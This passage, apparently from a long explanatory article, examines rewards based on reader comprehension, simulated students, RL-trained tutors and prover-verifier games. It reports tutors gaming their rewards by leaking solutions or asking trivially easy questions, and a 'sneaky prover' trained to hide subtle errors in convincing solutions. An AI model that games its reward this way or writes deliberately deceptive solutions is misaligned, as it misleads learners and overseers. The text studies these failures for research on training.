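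The formulas gave better scores to the summaries that left readers less able to answer the questions, and the ratings barely favoured either kind. A reward model trained on these ratings would have learned almost no preference for the human summaries. Readers gave the lowest average score for simplicity to the summaries that GPT-4 had been asked to make simple.

Guo and colleagues say in their discussion that recall was also better for the human summaries, but their results don't support this. The recall measure was also weak, because it counted words that participants' accounts shared with the summary. The evidence for a difference in comprehension therefore comes only from three multiple-choice questions per text.

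Those questions tested only whether readers could find and follow information, not whether they remembered it, because participants answered with the summary still on the screen. None asked the reader to apply a finding to a new case. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand and used the same ones for all seven versions. The paper doesn't specify which text Llama 3 worked from. If it was the human summary, that summary would contain every answer, but GPT-4 might have left some out because it had seen only the abstract. Readers would then have missed those questions because the information was absent, not because GPT-4 had explained it badly.

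The automatic measures give some support to this explanation. Guo and colleagues tested whether ten of them could predict how many questions a reader got right. After they removed careless or unusually fast or slow participants, only QAEval was a significant predictor. It generates questions from a reference text, here the human summary, and checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary being evaluated, so it measures whether that summary contains what the human one does. Measures of shared wording, such as ROUGE and BLEU, did not predict comprehension in this stricter sample, though ROUGE weakly predicted it in the full sample.

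Missing information is a failure for the reader, but the ratings did not reflect it. A reader who sees only one summary has little way of knowing what it omits.

All five ratings predicted comprehension when the researchers compared individual readings. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points in the share of questions answered correctly. With three questions, that is at most about a seventh of one question. The corresponding figure for QAEval, an automatic check of content, was 3.9, so it predicted comprehension about as well as readers' ratings did.

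Readers who spent longer on the task tended to score higher, so it is doubtful whether reading time should be penalized. People who called themselves experts on a topic did worst. Only 21% of them got all three questions right, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered the topic. Since the researchers had excluded people with medical training, some of these "experts" were probably clicking through carelessly.

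The human summaries came from a collection called CELLS, which also appears in the readability research. When Cachola and colleagues had their best language-model judge score CELLS summaries for reading ease, the average was 2.23 out of 5, close to the scores of abstracts for experts. They recommended that researchers stop treating the collection as plain language. Yet people understood CELLS summaries better than GPT-4's. The judge did not score GPT-4's versions, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other, but people clearly learned from CELLS summaries despite their low average score for reading ease.

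### When readers choose a version for "Understanding"

A preference for simplified text can be mistaken for a test of understanding. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, showed scientists and engineers from other fields two summaries of a computer-science paper, one written by an expert and the other a simplification of it by GPT-4o-mini. Under the heading "Understanding", participants chose the simplified version in 73 of 92 judgements.

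Under that heading, the study asked participants which version made the paper's main objective easier to understand, but did not ask them to state the objective. In one pair, the model changed the expert's "latent variables" to "hidden elements". A biologist may well prefer "hidden elements" and still not know what is hidden or why it helps. Im and Färber note that such substitutions can lose precision.

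The participants may have been right, because the original summaries were dense and written for specialists. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, compared the model with people who were also writing for the public. Three questions about each summary would have shown whether the 73 choices reflected better comprehension, and would have added only a few minutes to each judgement.

### Feeling that one has learned

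In Guo and colleagues' study, the ratings did not reflect a difference in comprehension. Classroom experiments show that self-reports can also favour the worse option.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly divided students in two Harvard physics courses into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture. The other group tried to solve the lecture's problems together before the instructor showed them the same solutions. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both groups received the same slides and handouts. After each class, the students reported how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. In all, 149 students took part.

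Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class outscored about 68% of those in the lecture but rated their own learning lower than about 71% of them did.

The researchers suggest that students mistook smoothness for learning. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. With either method, students who considered the instructor effective felt they had learned more, and they mostly took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. Deslauriers and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, closer to reading a chatbot's answer, in which students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer speaking either fluently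 or haltingly. Those who saw the fluent lecturer expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

This doesn't mean that a harder text is better. The physics students put their effort into physics, while a patient who has to decode "doctor-gated tablet pause" learns nothing about kidneys from the effort.

A negative result like this one is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that ratings weakly predict comprehension. Students who feel that they have learned more than their classmates may often be right, because some students are better prepared or more attentive. In the physics courses, this link was stronger among students who already knew more. But a training reward is used to compare two answers, which is more like comparing two teaching methods, and students felt they had learned more from the method that taught them less.

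Active learning doesn't always make students feel that they have learned less. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised trial in which students swapped methods, medical students felt that they had learned more from the active sessions. They were older and had at least one degree, which may have made them better judges. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* is consistent with the Harvard result. In classrooms with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classrooms with little. In a small study of research-methods workshops, *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016), an active version was associated with more knowledge and confidence but no higher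 satisfaction. The relationship between self-reports and learning seems to depend on the students and the setting, so a developer can't correct for it by treating lower ratings as a sign of more learning.

### Asking for an explanation first

A simple exercise can lower people's ratings of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the exercise, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) developed to study the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

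People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A user who asks a language model for a capital city will usually know whether they have learned it, but self-ratings are least reliable for explanations of mechanisms, such as why ramipril can harm the kidneys.

A developer could ask raters to explain an answer in their own words before rating it. This would probably lower the ratings, but it might not make raters much better at identifying which answer taught them less. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also makes people realize they understand unrelated ones less well than they thought. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence, which would lower the ratings of good and bad answers alike. The raters' written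 explanations would be more useful than their ratings because someone could grade them.

The wording of a self-rating also matters. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people asked whether they understand how a device works may answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone, not to learn about radio waves. It is more important for the ramipril patient to know when to ring the doctor than to know how the drug works. A tester has to decide which kind of understanding the reader needs and ask about that.

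### Working with a chatbot and then without it

All these tests assume that the reader has only read something. People also use language models to do tasks, and someone who does a task well with a model's help can seem to understand it when they don't.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. The lessons covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three school years. During practice sessions, some pupils used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. Later, all the pupils worked without AI.

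| Group | Grades during practice, compared with control | Grades afterwards without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | The harm largely disappeared |

Practice grades would have ranked both chatbots far above the textbook. When pupils worked without the chatbots, neither group showed a benefit that matched its practice grades, and the GPT Base pupils did worse than if they had never had one. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these pupils used the model as a crutch. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that pupils copied flawed answers without understanding them, and that how much the GPT Base pupils thought they had learned did not match their performance.

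The experiment doesn't show which safeguard helped, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both withheld answers and used teachers' input, which could have made its help more accurate. The experiment also didn't vary how clear the explanations were, so we can learn little from it about wording. Even a clear solution might do the same harm if it lets a pupil skip the work.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xinyue Chen and colleagues in which highly automated note-taking reduced people's effort but also how much they later understood and remembered. An intermediate level of help kept them more engaged. For pupils, a reward based on the quality of the finished work could therefore favour help that leaves them learning less, even if a program marked the work with perfect accuracy.

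Whether an unaided test is fair depends on what the person will need to do alone. Someone who asks a model to convert a recipe from cups to grams loses little by forgetting the method, because they can ask again. The ramipril patient can also ask again when they get a stomach bug, but to ask the right question they have to remember that vomiting is relevant to taking ramipril.

### The cost of testing people

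Comprehension tests are expensive at the scale of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues paid participants $1 for each summary and had five people read each version. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each, the number Clark and colleagues used in their small experiment, five readers per answer at $1 each would cost $800,000. A delayed test would also hold up every training step until the readers came back.

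The developer would also need a very large supply of readers. Someone who has read one of the 16 answers already knows something about the subject, so they can't show what any of the other 15 would teach a newcomer. Preference ratings need fewer people, since one rater can compare many answers to the same question. A language model that plays the reader can start afresh each time, and a proposed reward called KnowledgeGain uses a simulated reader of this kind.

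## Rewarding what a simulated reader learns

To turn a comprehension test into a reward, a developer writes questions from a trusted source. A simulated reader answers them from background knowledge, reads one candidate text, and then retakes the test without access to the text. The developer rewards the text that raised the score more, or keeps it as a training example.

For the ramipril patient, the source would be the NHS guidance. Suppose a simulated patient gets 1 of 6 questions right before reading an answer, 2 after reading the confident answer and 5 after reading the plain one. Training would favour the plain answer. The first test doesn't affect this ranking, because the patient's starting score is the same for both answers. It matters only when a developer compares texts on different subjects.

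*KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) applied this procedure to news articles about research papers. For each paper, a language model writes six questions from the abstract. Two are true-or-false, two are multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and two require an inference. Every question has an "I do not know" option. The researchers count this answer as wrong but record it separately, to distinguish filling a gap in a reader's knowledge from correcting a false belief.

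They first tried the test on 30 undergraduates in science and engineering. The students covered 30 topics, reading ten as abstracts, ten as professional news articles and ten as posts on X. Scores rose by 58.6 percentage points after news articles, 54.0 after abstracts and 26.7 after posts. The difference between news articles and abstracts was not statistically significant. Posts leave out many of the facts in the abstract, so their smaller gain is better evidence that the test detects missing content than that it detects unclear wording. Posts took only 36 seconds to read, compared with 168 for news articles. A developer who divided the gain by reading time would therefore reward the posts, even though students still got half the questions wrong after reading them.

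### Making a language model answer like a student

Testing people on every draft would be too slow, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The main difficulty was that a language model answers questions too well. Its pretraining data included many of the facts, it can often guess the right option from the wording, and it can look up the rest if the article is in its context. Telling it to act like a student does not remove any of these advantages.

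The researchers added four things, one at a time:

| Reader | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" | Divergence from students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.953 |
| + personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.897 |
| + memory bottleneck | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.613 |
| + "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.381 |
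| + stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.023 |

The five personas came from patterns in the students' answers. One is a "heavy abstainer" who gives up unless the answer is obvious, and another is an "overconfident misreader" who skims and mixes up details. The personas barely changed the scores. The memory bottleneck changed them more. The model writes two short versions of what a reader might remember, a program picks one, and the model answers using only that version.

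Even with the "I do not know" option, the simulator was rarely wrong. Having it state probabilities mostly fixed this. A model that has to name one answer tends to name the most likely one every time, so a hundred simulated readers make the same choice. Instead, the model gives each option a probability, for example 45% for the right answer, 30% for a wrong one and 25% for "I do not know", and a program randomly draws an answer according to those probabilities.

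The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the students' shares of the three outcomes and the simulator's. The KL penalty uses the same measure. The fall from 4.953 to 0.023 overstates the improvement. Students chose "I do not know" 24.1% of the time, and the direct model never did. The formula divides the students' share by the model's, so the divergence is infinite unless the researchers replace the zero with a tiny number. The published 4.953 matches a replacement of about one in a billion, while one in a thousand would have given about 1.6. The later fall from 0.381 to 0.023 doesn't depend on this choice.

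The comparison also seems to cover only the posts on X. Students scored 21.8% before reading them and 48.6% afterwards, which averages to the 35.2% in the table, whereas the averages for news and abstracts are around 50%. Combining the two tests makes the simulator look more accurate than it is, because its errors partly cancel. It answered too many questions correctly before reading and chose "I do not know" too often after a post. Measured separately, the divergences were 0.090 before reading and 0.119 after a post. They were much smaller after news (0.021) and abstracts (0.007), though the researchers had tuned the simulator to these same students' answers.

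The simulator matched the students poorly on individual questions, where its share of correct answers differed from theirs by an average of 33 percentage points. It can therefore imitate their overall mix of right and wrong answers without tending to miss the same questions.

### A strong preference and a small gain

Soós and colleagues then built a collection of 2,747 abstracts, each with questions and several candidate articles written by a language model. They kept the candidates for which the simulated readers showed a positive gain, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate them. The model never received a reward for an article of its own, so the study doesn't show what reinforcement learning on this measure would do. The researchers leave that to future work and warn that a model trained that way might overfit to the generated questions or to quirks of the simulator.

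For comparison, the original Qwen3-4B drafted an article and then revised it as a strict editor would. Paid participants took the tests before and after reading, giving 640 readings across 20 topics.

| Measure | Draft-and-revise articles | Articles from the trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | +0.014 |
| Share correct after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | +0.026 (p = .032) |
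| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | +0.011 (p = .695) |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | +0.058 (p = .048) |

The difference in raw gain is one more correct answer for every 15 articles read, and could easily be due to chance. About half of the advantage after reading existed before reading. Normalised gain shows a clearer benefit, and a second statistical analysis supported it (p = .015), but its size depends on the averaging method. Computed from the average scores in the table, the normalised gains are about 0.76 and 0.79, so the difference shrinks to about 0.04.

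Yet when participants saw both articles alongside the abstract, they preferred the trained model's in 87.0% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the trained model's articles 1.9 points higher, although the two groups of readers differed by only about a sixth of a question in their final scores. The percentage measures how consistently people favoured one article, so it can be high even when the advantage is slight, as long as everyone notices it.

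The preference may still reflect something valuable that the test missed. When participants gave a reason, 62% chose accuracy and 25% clarity. With the abstract beside them, they could spot an invented detail even if it had no bearing on the six questions. Both kinds of article conveyed most of what the test asked about, which left little room for a difference in learning. Unlike in the Harvard physics classes, readers did learn more from the version they preferred, but a developer who saw only the 87% would badly overestimate how much more.

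The human results also cannot show that the filter was responsible. Unlike the baseline, the trained model had learned from another model's articles, and imitation alone might have improved its writing. Only a test with simulated readers separated these effects. Training on all the articles gave an average raw gain of 0.149, and training on the filtered ones gave 0.168. But the same simulator had chosen the filtered articles, so the test was not fully independent of the filter.

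Some articles suggest how filtering might help. One question was whether volcanic products intermediate between basalt and rhyolite were common at Yellowstone in a certain period. The baseline article discussed both rocks but didn't mention that intermediate products were absent. The trained model's article did, so a reader could answer the question.

Simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated across topics. That is a bad sign for reinforcement learning, which compares several articles about the same paper and needs the simulator to rank them by how much people would learn. Automatic alternatives did no better. A language-model judge's estimates of how much each article would teach had a correlation of 0.17 with people's normalised gains, and the confidence interval included zero.

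### Tutors rewarded for a student's success

Tutoring systems can also be rewarded for learning, since a student's next answer gives some indication of whether the tutor's last reply helped. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) scored possible tutor replies by combining the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct with GPT-4o's rating of the teaching. They then trained a Llama model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies. After training, the predicted chance of a correct answer following the model's replies rose to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors.

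The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has miscalculated the profit. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost money and told the student to try again (predicted success 0.33). GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked for the total (0.59). The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" (0.84). Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a student can divide 50 by 2 without learning what profit is, and the predicted success doesn't reflect whether they learned it.

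No real students took part, and GPT-3.5 had played the students in the underlying conversations. On average, two volunteers ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to get a correct answer, but their rankings agreed with each other barely more than by chance.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor model with reinforcement learning on whole conversations. The tutor discussed a mathematics problem with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, which then tried the same problem several times with the conversation still in its context. The reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if a language-model judge found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

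Without a penalty for leaking the solution, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 points, and the tutor leaked the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.75$, the success rate rose by 25.3 points, and the tutor leaked the solution in 10.6% of conversations. The size of the penalty determines which behaviour gets the higher reward. If leaking leads to success every time and patient teaching leads to success 60% of the time, patient teaching gets an average reward of 0.60, while leaking gets 0.75 under a penalty of 0.25 and 0.25 under a penalty of 0.75. Some tutors did something between leaking and patient teaching, and asked for fragments of the solution, such as "2+3=?".

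In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test to reduce the reward for leaking. Their reward is the student's normalised gain on a problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. Before this test, a program hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student model can use only what it wrote itself. If the score falls, the penalty is the simple difference between the two scores. A drop from 5 correct answers out of 6 to 4 is therefore penalised by only 0.17, whereas ordinary normalised gain would count it as −1. A conversation also gets no reward for learning if a judge finds that the tutor made a false statement or handed over the solution.

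The researchers removed these safeguards one at a time from a tutor with 4 billion parameters. Without the judge's checks, it handed over solutions in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, while the student's gain was almost unchanged, at 0.23 instead of 0.25. The tutor kept handing over solutions because hiding its words from the student had removed the reward for doing so but had not added a penalty. Each version was a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

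Much of the gain may have come from the student's own attempts. One untrained tutor sent the student an empty message in 70% of its turns, and the student still gained 0.10. Competent tutors all produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues call the simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks. On one of these, a model trained to judge teaching rated the full 4-billion-parameter tutor's replies above human teachers' replies 78% of the time, compared with 56% for a version trained without the new problem.

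The reward also changed how the tutors taught. In the largest model, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, although the reward did not explicitly include them. Requests for the student to work independently disappeared. Independent practice helps over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

### How closely simulated students resemble real ones

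Macina and colleagues gave their simulated student no persona, so its mistakes were real failures of a small language model and not necessarily the ones a child would make. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with those of real middle-school pupils. When a pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 with instructions to behave like a student made the same one about 2% of the time. The best model fine-tuned on real conversations did so about 8% of the time. A tutor trained with such students gets much of its practice correcting mistakes that differ from those of real pupils.

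*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) trained simulators on the records of individual learners. Its chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted with the player's history. The paper then used a simulator trained on many players to reward a chess tutor for advice that led the simulated player to a better move. Competitive players found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for one trained without reinforcement learning.

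That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a realistic student, because the better tutor's reward also penalised inaccurate descriptions of the board. The study's other measure is how often a simulator reaches the correct move after guidance. This measure is also flawed, because it would give a perfect score to a simulated student that always understood the tutor, which few real students do.

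Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for using human data. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model to write hints for people judging whether a text came from a person or an AI. Their simulator learned from 21,263 human decisions. New participants who saw the hints were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, over 8 percentage points more than with any alternative, including the same method trained on a language model's imitation of the human decisions. The experiment measured decisions about the text in front of people, not what they remembered, but it did test the trained model on real readers.

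Woo and colleagues use a formula instead of a language model to simulate a learner's answers. The formula calculates the chance of a right answer from the learner's knowledge and misconceptions. The program that adapts the readings sees only the learner's answers, as a teacher would. Adapted readings clearly helped in computer science, had a small and inconclusive benefit in chemistry, and were neutral to slightly harmful in biology. The researchers set the formula's weights by hand, so these results show how the adaptation works under their assumptions about reading, which might not hold for real students.

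### Raising the score without teaching

A policy can learn to write for the test questions without seeing them. If questions about medicines usually ask which illnesses matter, training will favour answers that list the illnesses and leave out the explanation of fluids and kidneys. Rewarding readability alone has a similar effect on content. *RephQA* (2025) tested this on public-health questions and reports that the reading grade of the answers fell by an average of 41.4%, while their accuracy often declined. Because a comprehension test protects only the content it covers, hiding some questions from training isn't enough if they ask about the same few facts in new words. Someone other than the author of the training questions should write the hidden set, using parts of the source that the training questions neglected.

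An answer can also supply conclusions without reasons. A reader told only "Ring your doctor if you vomit" can answer a question about vomiting, but not one about a patient who can't drink after a mouth operation. Testing the reader on transfer questions like the second one rewards the policy for including the explanation, provided that it can't predict the new case and add it to the list of reasons to ring. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes another safeguard, for training a model to write explanations that help a student model reach a known solution. Repeating the solution would raise the student's chance of producing it, so a second part of the reward favours explanations whose steps are plausible to the student model given only the question.

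Uncertainty is especially easy to lose. KnowledgeGain's instructions for checking questions rule out words such as "reported" and "estimated" and require each question to read as a universal fact. The preferred wording asks which chemical "has the strongest association" with a cancer, even if the source is a single study. An article that presents a tentative finding as settled can then score as well as a careful one. Some personas make this worse because they have instructions to misremember or ignore cautious wording. Soós and colleagues recognise that optimising for gain could sacrifice nuance and caution, and they also checked accuracy against the abstract. A more direct safeguard is to ask how strong the evidence is, or to include questions whose right answer is "the study cannot show this".

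The policy may also learn to exploit the simulator's quirks. Woo and colleagues' simulated learner treats short statements as clearer, and it gives up misconceptions more readily when a passage contains phrases like "rather than" or "instead of". They did not train a writer against it, but a policy rewarded by this learner could raise its score with short sentences full of "rather than", even if they corrected nothing. The weaknesses of language-model readers are less obvious, and so harder to guard against. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tutors, warns about studies in which the same or closely related models play the student, set the reward and judge the result. Using a different simulator for the final test would expose some of these tricks, but two language models may share a weakness that people don't have.

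The best check is to have new people read a sample of the answers. Guo and colleagues paid $1 per reading. At that rate, having five people read each of 200 answers would cost $1,000, and a developer could repeat this at intervals during training. If simulated scores kept rising and human scores didn't, the developer would know to stop. A check of this size should catch a policy that has begun to leave out the advice about vomiting. It would probably miss a policy whose answers teach slightly less than before, since 640 readings were too few to distinguish KnowledgeGain's difference in raw gain from chance.

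## Rewarding answers that a weaker model can check or use

A developer who scores a text by what a simulated reader learns needs questions about the text or a new problem for the reader to solve. Other researchers also use a small language model as the reader but need only the correct answer to the original problem. Some reward a large model when the small one can tell the large model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Others reward the large model when the small one can finish a solution that the large model started.

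### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions that a small one can check, building on a game that Anil and colleagues described in 2021. By "legibility" they mean that reasoning is clear and easy to check, and their experiments measure checkability. Their game has three players:

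- The helpful prover is a large model that writes solutions to school mathematics problems. It earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing.
- The sneaky prover is the same model with an extra instruction to slip in a subtle flaw. It earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
- The verifier is a much smaller model that reads a solution and gives it a score. A convincing solution is one with a high score.

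In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's pretraining used about a thousand times as much compute. As in RLVR, a program grades each solution only by its final answer.

Each round first trains the verifier like a reward model, on pairs of solutions to the same problem, except that the better solution is determined by the answer key instead of a rater. The solutions come from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them are correct. The prover then trains in both roles against this verifier. At the start of the next round, both models return to their original parameters, and only the collected solutions carry over.

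A perfect result would be both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximate versions of both.

The reward that worked best starts from the verifier's score for a solution, $V$, and subtracts the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Calling the result $V'$, the reward is

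$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role.

### One round with invented scores

In one of OpenAI's sample problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The four solutions and all the scores below are invented. Each role would normally have its own solutions, but using the same four for both makes the rewards easier to compare.

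| Solution | Father's age | Verifier's score $V$ | $V'$ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spells out every step | 45 (right) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| "9, so 45" | 45 (right) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fluent, but has 5 × 9 = 36 | 36 (wrong) | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rambles about family life | 12 (wrong) | −1.6 | −2.1 | −1 | −1 |

The average score is 0.5. Training makes the step-by-step solution more likely in the helpful role and the fluent one with the bad multiplication more likely in the sneaky role. The terse solution loses 1 point in the helpful role even though it is correct, while the fluent wrong one loses only 0.7.

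In the next round, the verifier's training data include fluent solutions that contain multiplication errors and are labeled wrong. Suppose the verifier now gives the third solution −1.0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The average falls to −0.05, so this solution earns −1 in the sneaky role, and the prover has to find another kind of error. The terse solution is now above average and earns 0.45 in the helpful role.

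OpenAI's real samples show a similar change. A sneaky solution from round 1 multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. One from round 3, for a problem about ages, multiplied a person's age by five instead of three. Every multiplication in it was correct, so a reader could find the error only by checking the solution against the problem.

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritised convincingness over correctness. They also tried a reward equal to the verifier's score for solutions that fitted the prover's role and −2 for all others. With this reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles that even a very small model could tell apart. The verifier could probably do well by recognising the sneaky style, without learning to find errors.

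### Accuracy, robustness and human judges

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, with no length penalty. Its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions got longer and began to include several ways of solving each problem. Later they became largely unintelligible, even when the final number was right.

In the main human study, 75 contractors each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds to judge each one. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements, excluding those of four contractors who did no better than chance.

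| What the prover was trained for | Accuracy | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Light training on human-written mathematics (starting model) | Lowest | Well |
| Correct answers only | Highest | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Correct answers that convince the verifier | About halfway between | As well as for the starting model |

The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, and by the end they judged them about as accurately as the starting model's. The game therefore raised the model's accuracy but left its solutions only about as easy to check as they were at the start. The comparison model was an extreme case, because its solutions eventually reached the maximum length. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that stopping its training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model.

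The verifier became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained new provers solely to attack it, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. With a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote degenerate text. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

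A more robust verifier does not guarantee that people can check the solutions. In another version of the game, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for the verifier's score, much as in RLHF. The verifier became somewhat more robust over the rounds, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This result comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. The finding that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds comes from the same pilot.

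### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that training with the game raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Combined with OpenAI's figure, these accuracies imply that the starting model got about 40% right.

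A loss of accuracy this large can cancel the benefit of easier checking. In 100 answers, the checkable model would give a user 40 wrong ones, and the other model would give 20. The user would have to miss errors at most half as often with the checkable model to accept no more wrong answers in total. OpenAI's figure of nearly twice as many judging errors is close to that break-even point, but it includes correct solutions that people rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted.

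Part of the tax may arise because the prover works out the answer in the same text that has to convince the verifier. It therefore can't use a method or shorthand that helps it solve the problem but is hard for a small model to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn its working into a readable proof.

### A solver and a translator

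Kim and Lee built this design. They train a solver only to get correct answers, then stop training it. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions for the verifier, keeping the solver's final answer even when it is wrong. They call such a translation faithful. In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the true answer, so that it can avoid it, and argues for a wrong one.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

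| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But accuracy doesn't show that the translations are easier to check, because a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also score 57.0%. The evidence on ease of checking is that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in round 2 than in round 1, and that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not measure legibility with people and call for studies that do.

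The ordinary game did unusually badly in this comparison. Kim and Lee note that their single prover had no private space to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its low accuracy. Giving it that space would be a simpler fix than adding a translator.

The translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. Under Kim and Lee's reward, such an explanation always loses 2 points if it is less convincing than average, but at most about 1.7 if it is more convincing. The loss is limited because they scale the scores within each group of four translations, so no score can be more than about 1.7 above the average. The reward therefore still favours persuasive explanations of wrong answers, which only a good verifier or a careful reader can catch.

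### Transfer utility

A reader may need to use a solution as well as judge it. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could do so with transfer utility, which has no sneaky role and no verdict. They took a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, and gave a weak model only its opening steps. The weak model then had to continue and reach the correct answer. If $\mu(x)$ is the share of problems that the weak model gets right after seeing the first $x$ per cent of the steps, transfer utility is the average

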